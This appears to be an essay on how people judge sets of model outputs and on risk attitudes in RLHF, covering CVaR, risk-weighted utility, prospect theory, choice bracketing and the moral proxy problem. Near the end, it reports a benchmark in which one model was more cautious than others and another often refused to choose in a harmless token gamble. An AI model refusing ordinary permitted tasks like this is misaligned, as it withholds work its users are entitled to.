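Some direct evidence about sets written by language models comes from *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026), which compared three methods for making Llama-3.1-8B's stories more varied. For each method and each of 30 prompts, three people read a set of five stories and scored the set from 1 to 5 on quality and on diversity. The table also shows an automated measure, the average distance between the stories' embeddings, calculated on a larger test with ten stories per prompt.

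| Method | Quality, human rating | Diversity, human rating | Distance between stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.226 |
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.135 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.236 |

In one case, the raters could clearly distinguish diversity from quality. They gave DivLM and DQO almost the same quality score but rated DivLM's sets a full point higher for diversity. DDPO's diversity rating is puzzling because its stories were the furthest apart on the automated measure, but people rated them barely more diverse than DQO's, which were much closer together.

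Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that poor quality lowered the diversity scores, because people may hesitate to call a set diverse when its stories are bad. DDPO's stories were bad, and only 1.7% of those in the larger test were complete. But the raters may have been judging diversity correctly. Five stories that break off before anything happens don't have five different plots, however different their words are. If so, embedding distance could be the flawed measure. Researchers could separate these explanations by damaging the stories in a varied set and a repetitive set equally, without changing their plots, and checking whether the difference in diversity scores shrinks.

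Solati Dehkordi and Lampos don't report how often raters agreed about sets, but they do report agreement on labels for single stories. On a sample of 100 stories, people agreed on the genre 81% of the time, on the tone 85% and on the style 89%. Agreement on the four quality labels, such as whether a story was complete, ranged from 92% to 100%. So people agreed less often on how to describe a story than on whether it had an obvious fault. These disagreements should carry over to judgments of a set's diversity, since two readers who assign different genres to the same story may count different numbers of genres in the set.

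*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DQO, describes a smaller test with side-by-side sets. For each of 18 prompts, participants saw four responses from a model trained with DQO and four from a model trained for quality alone, in random order. They rated which set was more diverse on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 meant a strong preference for DQO. The average score favoured DQO for 17 prompts and was exactly 0.5 for the other. The average across all prompts was 0.66, a moderate preference for DQO.

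Chen and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, make the same comparisons. In their published data, its scores have a correlation of only about 0.41 with people's, though they describe the two as highly correlated. The scores matched on the direction of the difference for most prompts, but often not on its size. On one prompt, people's score was almost neutral at 0.51, while the model's was 0.80. A developer could therefore use such a model to check which of two training methods produces more variety overall, but its scores for individual sets would be less reliable.

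In both studies, the researchers told people to rate diversity. Their results show that people can recognise variety, at least when the differences are large, but not how much of it they want. A rater might give a set of five stories 5 out of 5 for diversity and still prefer a set with less variety and one outstanding story. Asking raters to choose between whole sets would reveal that preference, but their choices could also be influenced by any of the effects found with snacks, job candidates and dinnerware.

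### Which judgment to trust

Judging a whole set can supply information that is missing when people judge one item at a time. Someone hiring for one job can't take the whole team into account, just as a rater who sees one picture can't take the others into account. But judging sets can also introduce errors, such as when people plan for boredom they won't feel or rate a good set lower because it includes something broken. Collecting more ratings won't remove these errors, just as it won't remove raters' preference for familiar text.

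A developer could often test whether raters' preference for variety benefits users by measuring users' later satisfaction. It could train one model on single-response judgments and another on set-level judgments, randomly assign users to them, and ask how satisfied they are with the responses. Users would have to see the responses as they normally would, all at once if they asked for a list, or days apart if they asked for one at a time. For lists, the developer could also record whether users went on to use any of the responses. If users of the set-trained model were no more satisfied, the raters' preference for variety would resemble the students' preference for three different snacks.

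This test wouldn't settle how often a model should draw a software engineer as a woman. A user who needs one picture may be equally satisfied with a man or a woman, and the objection to a hundred pictures of men doesn't come from that user's experience. A developer could instead check whether raters hold such preferences consistently. Raters who want women in about a third of the pictures when they see sets of ten should want roughly the same share in sets of thirty, and should still want it after learning how much it would lower quality. The conference desserts suggest that raters' preferences could fail even the first check.

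## Risk attitudes and variance in quality

A model's responses can also differ in how good they are, and people may object to that even if they don't care about variety. Suppose raters give every response from policy P a score of 7. They give policy Q's responses a 9 in 95% of cases and a 0 in the other 5%, when it fails. Q has the higher average, 8.55, so the RLHF objective favours it unless the KL penalty outweighs the difference. Many people would still choose P for advice about drug doses.

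### Three kinds of aversion to bad responses

One reason to choose P is that a failure may be worse than its score suggests. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, someone who maximises expected utility is averse to risk if their utility is concave, meaning that each extra point adds less than the one before. Suppose that responses worth 7 and 9 have those numbers as their utilities, but a failure has utility $z$. The expected utility of Q is then

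$$0.95 \times 9 + 0.05z = 8.55 + 0.05z$$

which is less than 7 if $z$ is below −31. A rater who values a failure at −40, for example, gives Q an expected utility of 6.55 and prefers P. This rater obeys the independence axiom, and a developer could satisfy them with ordinary training by scoring every failure −40.

A person might instead accept the scores as they are but judge each policy by its worst responses. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score over the worst share α of a policy's responses:

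$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} F_\pi^{-1}(t)\,dt$$

Here $F_\pi^{-1}(t)$ is the score that a share $t$ of the responses fall at or below. Half of the worst tenth of Q's responses are failures and the other half score 9, so their average is 4.5, compared with 7 for P. P has the higher average only if α is below 22.5%, and at 5% the measure includes only Q's failures.

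The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) counts every response but can give more weight to the worse ones. List the possible responses from worst to best, with utilities $u_1 \le \dots \le u_n$ and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Then

$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i + \dots + p_n)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

The rater is certain to get at least $u_1$. Each step up from there adds its size multiplied by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of getting at least that far and $r$ is the risk function, with $r(0)=0$ and $r(1)=1$. If $r(p)=p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r$ is convex, like $p^2$, improvements that are less than certain count for less than they do in expected utility. Q has one step, from 0 to 9, so its value is $9\,r(0.95)$.

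| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7 | 8.55 |
| Expected utility, with a failure valued at −40 | 7 | 6.55 |
| CVaR of the worst tenth | 7 | 4.5 |
| REU with $r(p)=p^2$ | 7 | 8.12 |
| REU with $r(p)=p^5$ | 7 | 6.96 |

CVaR is a special case of REU in which $r$ stays at zero until $p$ reaches $1-\alpha$ and then rises linearly to 1. For the worst tenth, $r(0.95) = 1/2$, which again gives 4.5.

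These attitudes can lead to the same choice for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup than a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of having some coffee. Likewise, one rater may choose P because failures are terrible, and another because P guarantees a decent response. Better scores for single responses are enough to represent the first rater's preference, but may not be enough to represent the second's.

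None of the three measures penalises variance as such. The economist Maurice Allais proposed adding a term for the spread of outcomes to expected utility, but a simple penalty for spread can rank a better policy below a worse one. Suppose a developer subtracts the standard deviation from the average score. P still gets 7, and Q gets 6.6. But a policy that scores 7 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise gets only 6.4, although its responses are never worse than P's and sometimes better. The penalty counts the unexpectedly good responses against the policy, though someone who dislikes bad responses has no reason to mind them.

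### Why votes don't reveal the cost of a failure

To choose between P and Q, a developer needs to know how many good responses make up for one failure. If a failure is worth −31, replacing a 7 with a failure loses 38 points and replacing a 7 with a 9 gains 2, so it takes 19 such gains to offset one failure. Comparisons of single responses don't provide this number, because they show only that raters prefer a 9 to a 7 and a 7 to a 0.

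Bradley–Terry scores do have magnitudes, but these depend on how often raters disagree. If 73% of raters prefer the response worth 9 to the one worth 7, the gap between the two responses' scores is 1. For the loss from a failure to be 19 times as large, the gap between the 7 and the failure would have to be 19, which means raters would choose the failure only about once in 180 million votes. No dataset could confirm a rate that low. If 1% of raters choose the failure by mistake, the estimated gap is only 4.6, which puts the failure at about −2 on the original scale, and Q wins easily.

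Whitfill and Slocum point out that raters would reject an obvious spelling mistake about as consistently as dangerous medical advice, so the size of the majority doesn't show which matters more. Most datasets also have only one vote on each pair of responses, so they can't show how often raters would disagree on it.

Whitfill and Slocum also tested their proposal to ask raters how much they would pay for an improvement, collecting over 25,000 answers from five people. The task took roughly 6 to 10% longer than ordinary voting. The amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than the Bradley–Terry model implies. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with a mean squared error 56% lower than that of a model trained on votes. However, the model trained on amounts had an advantage because it was tested on the same kind of data it had learned from. The payments were hypothetical,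 and they measure utility only if each extra dollar is worth the same to the person paying.

A question about lotteries measures the trade-off without using money. A developer could ask how often Q would have to fail for the rater to find it exactly as good as P. If the rater names a failure rate of $p$, then $9(1-p) + pz = 7$, and so

$$z = 9 - \frac{2}{p}$$

| Failure rate at which P and Q are equally good | Value of a failure | Gains from 7 to 9 that offset one failure |
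|---|---|---|
| 5% | −31 | 19 |
| 1% | −191 | 99 |
| 0.1% | −1,991 | 999 |

Even a rater who obeys every axiom has to answer a question of this kind, and the result is very sensitive to the answer. A rater with only a vague sense of the difference between 1% and 0.1% could change the value assigned to a failure tenfold. The developer also has to specify whether the question is about one response or many, since people may accept a risk more readily when it repeats.

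### How people choose between lotteries

The calculation of $z$ assumes that raters weigh outcomes by their probabilities. In 1953, Allais devised a pair of choices in which most people don't. In their 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky tested a version with smaller amounts on 72 people. The amounts were hypothetical and in Israeli pounds, of which a typical family then earned about 3,000 a month.

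In the first choice, people could take 2,400 for certain or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the certain amount. In the second, they could take a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% chose the chance of 2,500. At least 61% sided with the majority both times.

No utilities can explain this combination. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies that

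$$u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.66\,u(2400)$$

and therefore that $0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$. The second choice implies the opposite. The only difference between the two choices is that the first adds a 66% chance of 2,400 to both options, which should make no difference under the independence axiom. This is the Allais paradox.

Kahneman and Tversky found the same inconsistency with simpler gambles. Of 95 people, 80% preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. But when both chances of winning were a quarter as large, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

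To explain such results, they proposed prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point and replace probabilities with decision weights. In simple cases, the value of a gamble is

$$\sum_k w(p_k)\,v(x_k)$$

where $v(x_k)$ is the value of a gain or loss and $w(p_k)$ is its decision weight. These weights are generally lower than the probabilities, but higher when the probabilities are small. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe the value function as concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains.

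The results for losses are relevant to failures. When a loss was likely, most people gambled to avoid it, with 92% preferring an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. When losses were very unlikely, 70% preferred a 0.2% chance of losing 3,000 to a 0.1% chance of losing 6,000. These last two options have the same average loss, so most people would accept rare failures twice as often if each was half as bad.

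People also seem to value removing a risk entirely more than reducing it. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 students to imagine an insurance policy that they found barely worth buying. They then offered a version with half the premium and a 50% chance of paying out after an accident. Under expected utility theory, a risk-averse person should prefer this version to the full policy, but 80% of the students turned it down. Raters might similarly value cutting a model's failure rate from 1% to zero more than cutting it from 2% to 1%, though both changes prevent the same number of failures.

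*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated most of the original questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, although most effects were smaller than in 1979.

Because of the decision weights, a developer can't read utilities directly from answers to lottery questions. A rater might value a failure at −31 but treat a 1% chance of one as if it were 5%. This rater will find P and Q equally good when Q fails 1% of the time, and the developer will infer that a failure is worth −191. Asking about several different failure rates could reveal the problem, because the inferred values wouldn't agree.

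### Is it irrational to break independence?

If the Allais choices are mistakes, a developer should try to correct for them. Buchak argues that they can be rational. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, a review of her book, describes a version with three prizes called Good, OK and Bad, which could equally be an excellent answer, a passable one and a useless one. Give these utilities of 10, 5 and 0, and let $r(p)=p^2$. A passable answer for certain is worth 5. An 89% chance of a passable answer, a 10% chance of an excellent one and a 1% chance of a useless one is worth

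$$0.99^2 \times 5 + 0.10^2 \times 5 = 4.95$$

so the certain answer is slightly better. If useless answers are likely anyway, an 11% chance of a passable answer is worth $0.11^2 \times 5 = 0.06$ and a 10% chance of an excellent one is worth $0.10^2 \times 10 = 0.10$, so the excellent answer is now the better bet. This reproduces the Allais pattern. On Buchak's view, a person's utilities and beliefs don't settle how much weight to give to worse results compared with better ones, and people may reasonably differ about it.

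Another argument against expected utility concerns small gambles. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that someone with concave utility who would turn down a coin flip to lose $100 or win $110 at any level of wealth must also turn down a coin flip to lose $1,000 or win any amount. A curved utility function therefore seems a poor explanation for everyday caution about money. The argument is weaker for a model's responses, since the quality of one response doesn't add to a stock of wealth.

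The main objection to breaking independence is that it leads people to abandon their own plans. Take the majority's choices between 3,000 and 4,000, and suppose the lottery has two stages. The first stage has a 75% chance of ending the lottery with nothing. Otherwise, the person chooses between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. At the start, planning to gamble gives a 20% chance of 4,000, and planning to take the certain amount gives a 25% chance of 3,000. The majority prefers the plan to gamble. But anyone who reaches the second stage faces the original choice, in which the majority takes the certain 3,000.

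Someone could exploit this by charging a small fee to switch from the safe plan to the risky one, and another to switch back at the second stage. The person paying would end up with the safe plan's outcome, minus the fees. They could avoid this by foreseeing their change of mind and keeping the safe plan, or by sticking to the risky plan after they stop wanting it. Either way, they have to accept an option they like less at the time. Philosophers still disagree about how serious such problems are. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) answers critics who raise the Allais preferences and Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss.

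When a trained policy gives a single response, nobody can change plans halfway, but the outcome still depends on two random steps, first the prompt and then the response. Suppose half of all prompts are so hard that any response scores 0, and the developer can use either P or Q for the rest. Across all prompts, the worst tenth of responses score 0 under either policy, so CVaR rates P and Q equally. On the answerable prompts alone, CVaR favours P by 7 to 4.5. A developer who uses CVaR must therefore decide whether to apply it to each prompt separately or to all prompts together. Expected utility ranks P and Q the same way in both cases.

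### Training on more than the average

Some comparisons don't depend on risk attitudes. One distribution of scores has first-order stochastic dominance over another if it is at least as high at every percentile:

$$F_1^{-1}(t) \ge F_2^{-1}(t) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

If one distribution dominates another, anyone who prefers higher scores should find it at least as good, whether they use expected utility, CVaR or REU. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, because Q is worse over its lowest 5% and better everywhere else.

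Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, built a training method on this idea. Like DPO, it uses responses that raters chose and responses they rejected. Each response has an implicit reward, the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO tries to raise the reward of each chosen response above that of the response it beat. The newer method instead sorts the chosen rewards $u$ and the rejected rewards $v$ from lowest to highest, compares those with the same rank, and minimises

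$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h\big(u_{(i)} - v_{(i)}\big)$$

where $h$ is a penalty such as $\log(1+e^{-\beta x})$, with β here setting its steepness. Sorting gives the cheapest way to match the two lists, which is a simple case of a mathematical problem called optimal transport.

For example, suppose the chosen responses have rewards of 2 and 6, and the responses they beat have rewards of 4 and 1. In the first pair, the chosen response has the lower reward, but after sorting, 2 exceeds 1 and 6 exceeds 4, so the chosen rewards dominate. The method therefore works even when the chosen and rejected responses come from different prompts. In 2024, it produced one of the highest-scoring seven-billion-parameter models on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. But the method can't show whether raters prefer P or Q, because the raters still judge single responses, and the rewards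 measure how far training has changed probabilities, not how good a policy's responses are.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, apply risk measures such as conditional value at risk (CVaR) to Nash learning from human feedback, which normally uses average win rates against a rival policy. Suppose response A always beats half of the rival's responses and always loses to the other half, while response B has an even chance against each. Both win half the time on average, but a cautious risk measure favours B because B still wins half the time against the responses that always beat A. Horwitz and colleagues report better safety with no statistically significant drop in how often raters prefer the model.

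The main version of the method applies the risk measure to the rival's responses. Against a fixed rival, the policy's own responses still count in proportion to their probabilities, so a rare failure gets no extra weight for being in the worst tenth of the policy's responses. The developer also chooses the risk measure, while the preference data are ordinary comparisons between responses.

### Whose attitude to risk?

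AI agents that book travel or invest money make risky choices for their users, so developers have to decide how cautious the agents should be. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate the problem with two diners. Both like a popular restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. One takes the chance, and the other books the dull restaurant. An agent that knew only their tastes and the odds would make the same choice for both.

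Clatterbuck and colleagues compare proxy agents, which copy their users' risk attitudes, with off-the-shelf tools, whose risk attitudes are set or limited by their developers. Which is better depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. A client who is cautious only as a way to get good results has lost nothing, but one who objects to the risk itself has a complaint. Clatterbuck and colleagues see considerable advantages in off-the-shelf tools, partly because some users might want reckless agents.

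Another reason is that risk attitudes are hard to measure. In one set of experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, 56 to 81% of people were averse to risk, depending on the condition. Different ways of asking often give inconsistent results for the same person, and hypothetical choices between lotteries predict real choices poorly. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that people's ratings of their general willingness to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10, are more reliable. They suggest using these ratings to match users to a few types of agent. For an international flight, the most cautious type would get its user to the airport six hours early, and the boldest one hour early.

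This evidence counts against relying on lottery questions alone, but self-ratings don't replace them. A user who answers 3 out of 10 might accept a failure rate of 5%, or only 0.1%. A developer could use the rating to narrow the range and then offer a choice between two or three concrete policies. Raters also judge responses that other people will receive. Buchak argues that someone who decides for people with unknown risk attitudes should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. On that view, a developer should choose P if some reasonable users would insist on it, even though the rest would get worse responses on average.

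Models have risk attitudes even if no one has asked users what they want. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a coin flip for 20 or nothing. They estimated the sure amount that each model considered as good as the coin flip, which would be 10 tokens for a risk-neutral model. It was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Because the sure amounts changed in steps of one token, the test could not show a result closer to neutral than GPT-5.6's. Newer models were also less sensitive to wording, probably because they calculated the expected value more often. Claude Opus 5, however, was more cautious than other leading models, and its choices varied more with how the researchers asked. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

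Risk neutrality about tokens didn't always extend to other choices. With dollars, the most advanced models became more cautious as the stakes rose. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it accepted about 8% less to avoid the risk. Some models were also more cautious when choosing for a person. Kimi K3 valued the coin flip at 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol valued it at 9.50 in both cases.

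All of these gambles had even odds, so they provide little evidence of how models treat a 5% chance of disaster. A model's choices between gambles also don't measure how much its responses vary in quality. A model could always choose the guaranteed tokens and still give a dangerous drug dose in one answer out of twenty.

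## One case or many

A user who asks a model one question gets one draw from its output distribution, while the developer who releases the model in effect takes millions. Policy Q from the previous section scores 9 in 95% of its responses and 0 in the other 5%, and policy P always scores 7. Over a million independent uses, Q will almost certainly score 0 between 49,000 and 51,000 times, and its average score will be very close to 8.55. A cautious user might still choose P, but for a developer who looks at the total, Q is practically certain to do better. Raters could judge the risk from either position, and their answers may depend on which one they take.

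### Samuelson's bet

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson recalls offering colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. A hundred bets would earn him $5,000 on average, and he would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,300.

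Samuelson thought this was a mistake. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet however much he had already won or lost. After 99 bets, he would rather stop than make the hundredth, so 99 bets are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none. If $u$ is his utility and $W_n$ is his wealth after $n$ bets, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u(W_{100})] < \mathbb{E}[u(W_{99})] < \dots < u(W_0)$$

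A high probability of winning doesn't change this, because the possible loss grows with the number of bets, up to $10,000.

Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred is therefore inconsistent with expected utility if the person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the series could lead to. Refusing it at their present wealth isn't enough. Suppose someone values each dollar above their present wealth at 1 and each dollar below it at 3.5:

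| Number of bets | Expected utility, compared with not betting |
|---|---|
| 1 | ½ × 200 − ½ × 350 = −75 |
| 2 | ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 700 = −25 |
| 100 | about 5,000 |

This person refuses one bet and two bets, as Samuelson's colleague did, and accepts a hundred. These choices are consistent, because once they are $100 ahead, they would accept another bet, since it can't take them below their starting point. The colleague said he would feel a loss more than a gain, which fits this pattern if he measures losses from where he began.

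Economists have since asked how common such exceptions are. In *Adding Risks*, Ross (1999) found conditions under which people who maximise expected utility refuse a favourable bet once but accept it if it repeats often enough. In *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Whelan (2024) reaches the opposite result for people who become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer, as economists usually assume people do. With one standard utility function, a person needs $401 in wealth to accept a single bet like the colleague's, but $1,103 to accept eleven. Whelan proves the result for small bets and relies on calculations for larger ones.

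Samuelson added that his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. Splitting a risk into small independent parts makes it safer, but taking on more risks of the same size does not. Insurance works because many owners share the risk of each ship, and a company that insured more ships without finding more owners would only increase the amount it could lose. A model's users don't share their results like this, so each user still faces the same 5% chance of failure, even though having more users makes the failure rate more predictable for the developer.

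### Adding up two gambles

People often fail to add up risks even when they see them on the same page. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to make two hypothetical decisions together:

| Decision | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: gain $240 (84% chose this) | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing (16%) |
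| Second | C: lose $750 (13%) | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing (87%) |

Most people (73%) chose A and D. Together, these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, since the $240 reduces the $1,000 loss. B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining $250, since the $1,000 prize exceeds the certain $750 loss, and a 75% chance of losing $750. B and C are therefore $10 better either way, yet only 3% chose them. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined results to another 86 people, all chose B and C.

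Each of the popular choices is reasonable by itself. A is worth $10 less than B on average, a modest price for certainty. D has the same average as C and offers a chance of losing nothing. But D is B with $1,000 taken off each result, so the two carry the same risk. People who choose A and D give up $10 on average to avoid that risk, then accept it in the second choice without getting a higher average in return.

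Narrow bracketing means treating each decision separately, and broad bracketing means treating them as one. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment in London with real money, paying in pounds at a hundredth of the original amounts. Of 53 people, 28% chose the dominated combination, A and D. Another 45 people chose directly among the four combinations, and none of them chose A and D. In a survey of a representative sample of Americans, with large hypothetical amounts, the share choosing it fell from 66% to 6% when people saw the combinations. Showing the combinations helped less with a different pair of decisions, where the share making the dominated choice fell from 50% to 29%, and Rabin and Weizsäcker could not explain why.

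The 28% understates how many people bracket narrowly, because a narrow bracketer who prefers B or C doesn't make the dominated choice. To estimate the true share, Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted a model to the survey answers in which some people bracket narrowly and others broadly, but all have the same tastes. They estimated that about 89% bracket narrowly, compared with 83% in their 2007 working paper. Education and mathematical skill made little difference.

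The problem also arises without people's liking for gambles when they face losses. Suppose a narrow bracketer would give up as much as $50 on average to avoid a certain gamble, but only $20 to avoid the same gamble when every result is $1,000 higher. If offered certainty at an average cost of $40 in the first case and $30 in the second, they will accept the first offer and refuse the second. Doing the reverse would have left them with the same risk and $10 more. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that every narrow bracketer can be led into such a loss if their caution about some gamble changes when all its results rise or fall by the same amount.

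These experiments show that many people don't bracket broadly, but they don't always show what people do instead. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2023) designed tests to identify how each person brackets. A narrow bracketer should make the same choice from a set of options whether the set is offered alone or as half of a larger decision, while a broad bracketer should care only about the totals, however the decision is divided. Across experiments on investing, sharing money and shopping, narrow bracketing best described 74% of people and broad bracketing 13%. In follow-up experiments, prompting people to examine both parts of the decision made more of them do so, but it led few more people to bracket broadly.

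The experiment on sharing money shows how misleading one part of a decision can be. People divided money between two strangers in two parts. In one part, the narrow bracketers gave the strangers $7.75 and $8.25 on average, while the broad bracketers gave the first stranger $14 and the second $2. In the other part, the broad bracketers gave the first stranger nothing and the second $12, so each received $14 in total. Someone who saw only the $14 and $2 split would have thought the broad bracketers unfair.

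### One patient or a thousand

Medical results for different patients are harder to add up than money that all goes to one person. In 1990, Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported that physicians and students often decided differently for one patient than for a group of similar patients. In one scenario, students were more willing to recommend a risky treatment with good average results for one woman with a blood condition than for many such women. Samuelson's colleague had the opposite preference, accepting a risk only when it was repeated.

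This difference has not replicated well. DeKay and co-authors repeated the blood-condition scenario with members of the public and did not find the original effect, although their sample was large enough to detect it. They later asked 69 resident physicians and medical students, along with 99 undergraduates, to rank nine flu vaccines and the option of no vaccine. Every vaccine gave better results on average than no vaccine, but some patients would have a reaction twice as bad as flu. Some participants ranked the options for one patient and others for a thousand. On a scale from 1 for the best option to 10 for the worst, no vaccine averaged about 8.4 for one patient and 8.2 for a thousand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Undergraduates who had judged one patient predicted that vaccination would look better for a thousand, but the actual rankings did not show this.

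Two findings have held up. First, people are usually more willing to take a favourable money gamble if they will play it many times, especially when they see the distribution of possible totals, though some experiments have found the reverse. Redelmeier and Tversky reported in 1992 that people are also more willing to accept a treatment for one patient's knee pain if it will be repeated. Second, repeating a treatment across different patients seems to make little difference to people's willingness to choose it. DeKay and co-authors suggest that people offset a person's losses with that person's gains, but not one patient's bad reaction with another's recovery. In a later survey, repetition made a risky treatment much more attractive to respondents who thought it right to add up the results, and had almost no effect on those who didn't. Physicians and others differed widely on whether adding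 up was right.

So a count of results over a million users may not affect raters the way a hundred coin tosses affected Samuelson's colleague. Some raters will add up the results, while others will imagine one user and apply the same answer to everyone.

### The moral proxy problem

Even if raters could take either view with ease, a developer would still have to decide which one matters. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. Her argument has five steps:

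1. An AI system that isn't morally responsible for its own choices makes them on behalf of people.
2. It could act for an individual, such as its user, or for someone who settles many choices at once, such as a designer or regulator.
3. An individual who faces a single choice may reasonably be cautious, even when every unit of what is at stake is equally valuable.
4. Someone who settles many independent choices should be neutral about risk in each, because the total will almost certainly be better.
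5. A system can't be both cautious and risk-neutral in the same choice, so its designers must first decide on whose behalf it acts.

One of Thoma's examples is a system that sends out rescue teams. It can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Compared with the certain option, the gamble saves either two more people or one fewer. This is the bet Samuelson offered, with lives in place of hundreds of dollars. Thoma thinks a person could reasonably choose the certain rescue. But over a hundred such choices, the gamble saves 150 people on average instead of 100, and it saves fewer than 100 in only about one of every 2,300 such series.

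The fourth step relies on the reasoning that Samuelson called a fallacy. If designers maximise expected utility and would prefer the certain rescue however many people they had already saved, they must also prefer it across a series of a hundred choices. Thoma replies that nobody in her example is inconsistent, because the individual faces only the single choice and the designer only the series. This doesn't prove that a cautious designer would be wrong. The case for neutrality depends on how unreasonable it seems to accept an almost certainly worse total, and it grows stronger as the number of choices increases.

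### Who bears the risk

Thoma's second example is a self-driving car that approaches a stumbling pedestrian while a car with two people in it comes up in the next lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills both people in the other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way. Thoma expects that many people would stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such situations, staying kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance of more than 250 deaths is over 99% if the cars stay and about 0.7% if they change lanes.

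The two views may be easier to reconcile here than they seem. Someone who is equally likely to be the pedestrian or either person in the other car has a 0.1% chance of dying if the self-driving car stays in its lane and a 0.067% chance if it changes lanes. Whatever their attitude to risk, they should want it to change lanes, because they can only live or die. Adding up the deaths therefore gives the answer the people at risk would choose before they knew their positions. The user's wish to avoid two deaths at once is a weak reason to overrule them.

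Medical advice can favour the individual's view instead. Suppose P and Q are two ways of answering a question about pain relief, and only the person asking is affected by the answer. If each of a million users prefers P, a developer who releases Q gives them all the policy they like less. Q's higher total doesn't compensate them, because no user receives the total. Thoma makes a similar point about her own examples. Users sometimes benefit from a common rule, as when cars coordinate to prevent traffic jams, but when the risks are independent, a cautious user gains nothing by accepting someone else's risk neutrality.

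Under Q, 50,000 users will have a failure they would have avoided under P. A developer could reply that the other 950,000 will be glad to have had Q, but their better answers don't help the users who got the failure.

The two views sometimes agree once the scores are accurate. If users prefer P only because a failure is much worse than its score of 0 suggests, correcting that score also gives P the higher average, so P is better for one user and for a million. The views conflict only if users are still cautious after the scores reflect how bad each response is.

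The developer's near-certainty also depends on failures being independent, as Thoma assumes in her examples, but copies of one model may fail together. Suppose the 5% is the chance that the model has learned a wrong dose for a drug and will give it to everyone who asks. Each user still has a 5% chance of a dangerous answer, and Q's average score is still 8.55, but either all million users get a good answer or all of them get a dangerous one. The developer then faces the same 5% risk as each user, with a million people affected, and having more users does not make the outcome more predictable.

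A single user can also face many cases. Thoma notes that people who often face the same risk may have reason to be risk-neutral about each instance. Someone who asks for a recipe every day can accept an occasional bad dinner in return for better ones on most days, but might ask about a dangerous drug only once.

Thoma argues that it seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that makes sense only when combined with many others, or to hold designers responsible for a bad overall result that comes from respecting users' caution. Reasonable people also disagree about risk, which is a reason to let users set their own level. But designers do settle many choices at once, and ignoring the combined result would mean ignoring deaths they can foresee. Thoma doesn't choose between the views, and elsewhere suggests that the answer may vary with the context.

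### Which frame to show raters

Ordinary RLHF combines the two views, though nobody is asked whether it should. Raters judge a response as one user would receive it, and training then maximises the average score, as a risk-neutral designer would. Thoma criticises a similar gap in the Moral Machine, a website that collected judgments about self-driving car crashes from people around the world. Its researchers hoped the answers would help in programming machines, but they asked about one crash at a time, with no uncertainty about the outcome. A designer can't learn from such answers how to treat risk across thousands of cases.

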